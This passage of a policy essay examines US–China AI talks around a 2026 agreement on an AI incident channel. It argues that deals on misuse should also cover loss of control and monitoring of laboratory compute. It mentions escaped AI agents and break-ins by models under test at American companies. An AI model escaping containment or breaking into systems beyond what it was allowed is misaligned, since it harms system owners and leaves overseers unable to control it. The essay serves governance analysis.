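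The agreements on military AI are a more recent example. The 2024 agreement between Xi and Biden covered only nuclear weapons. If Bessent's account is right, Xi and Trump extended it to all major military actions two years later. The first agreement encouraged Zheng because it showed that rivals can still agree about risks that neither could accept. But the two governments have expanded only the scope of their understanding. They have not added a definition, a duty to report or a way to check compliance, which an agreement about laboratories would need most.

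It is also doubtful how far the shared interest extends. Neither government wants a terrorist to be able to design a pathogen, but they disagree about which remedies would favor neither side. China has put open models at the center of its international AI strategy, so a ban on releasing dangerous weights would hurt Chinese companies more than American ones. Bessent treats Chinese models as part of the misuse problem. He told CNBC that American laboratories must stay ahead because their lead is the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers already use.

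Some work on misuse would produce tools that also help against loss of control. If American and Chinese officials agreed on how to test a model's hacking ability, they could later run the same test on models that a company had not released. A procedure for reporting a terrorist attack that used AI would work equally well for reporting an escaped AI agent. But common rules about what models must refuse, or lists of suspicious users, would not show what a laboratory is training. To check that, inspectors would need ways to monitor what chips are computing, and an agreement on misuse would give nobody a reason to develop those methods.

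### The "fig leaf", the exemption and the time available

Toner complains that some advocates of nonproliferation treat misuse as a "fig leaf" for their worries about AI takeover, and lose credibility as a result. She was not writing about diplomats, and Bessent may be worried only about hackers.

The same tactic could do more damage in a negotiation. Beijing already suspects the United States of using security as a cover for holding back a competitor, which is why the state broadcaster asked for a clear line between the two. If American officials presented an agreement as a measure against terrorists and later proposed to inspect Chinese laboratories under it, they would confirm that suspicion. Negotiators could avoid this by stating both concerns from the start, even if they settled only the easier one at first.

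Another risk is that the exemption for the leading powers becomes permanent, as it seems to have done for the nuclear-weapon states. An agreement aimed at outsiders would create offices and experts whose job was to watch them. The two governments could point to it whenever someone asked what they were doing about AI, and companies in both countries could build their plans around the freedom it left them. Setting a fixed date in the first agreement for talks about the members' own laboratories would reduce this risk a little. It would work better if other countries made their help with chip controls depend on it.

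Holding the AI talks within the trade negotiations adds to the problem. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry described the September session as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultations. Officials bargaining over tariffs and chips may treat a safety measure as a concession and demand something in return. If the trade negotiations broke down over soybeans, the AI talks could end too.

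Agreeing in small steps is a good plan only if the later steps are in place before the most dangerous AI systems are built. The two countries took 28 months to get from the Geneva talks of May 2024 to the September 2026 agreement on a channel, which still has no published rules. At the sixfold yearly rate that Ho and colleagues estimated, the computing power needed for a given level of ability fell about 65-fold over those months. If negotiations continue at the same pace, agreements on misuse, then on inspections, and then on limits could easily take a decade. Many of the people who propose slowing AI down expect the most dangerous systems much sooner than that.

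### The only agreements on offer

The reply to these objections is that nothing stronger is available. Trump rejects global regulation, Bessent says a pause is impossible, and China will not accept rules that keep it behind. Even the Center for American Progress, which wants the two countries to discuss slowing down, did not expect a treaty from the September talks. Sun sees it as an advantage that an alert system requires the two sides only to recognize that they are both vulnerable. In ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, says that regular contact between officials could make the relationship more durable than one that depends on two leaders getting along.

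Manoj Harjani, who studies AI governance in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that the alert system is easily achievable but will do little to change the competition, because companies on both sides will keep seeking an advantage.

The reply is a convincing defense of signing an agreement on misuse. Such an agreement could prevent some attacks, and refusing it would not bring a limit on training any closer. But the reply does not justify leaving out loss of control, because some measures against that risk would require very little more from the two governments. The September text refers to "AI incidents" without specifying who must have caused them. Officials could define an incident by what an AI system did, so that an agent loose on foreign computers would count whether a criminal had released it or a laboratory had lost track of it. They could also use their exchange on testing to discuss how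 to run a hacking test without letting the model onto the internet. Neither step would slow a training run or reveal how good a country's best model is.

But each government would have to admit mistakes by its own companies to its main rival. At first this would mostly embarrass the United States, because the known break-ins by models under test happened at American companies. American officials could still reasonably accept that, since they would learn about Chinese accidents in return and could explain the next American accident before Beijing mistook it for an attack.
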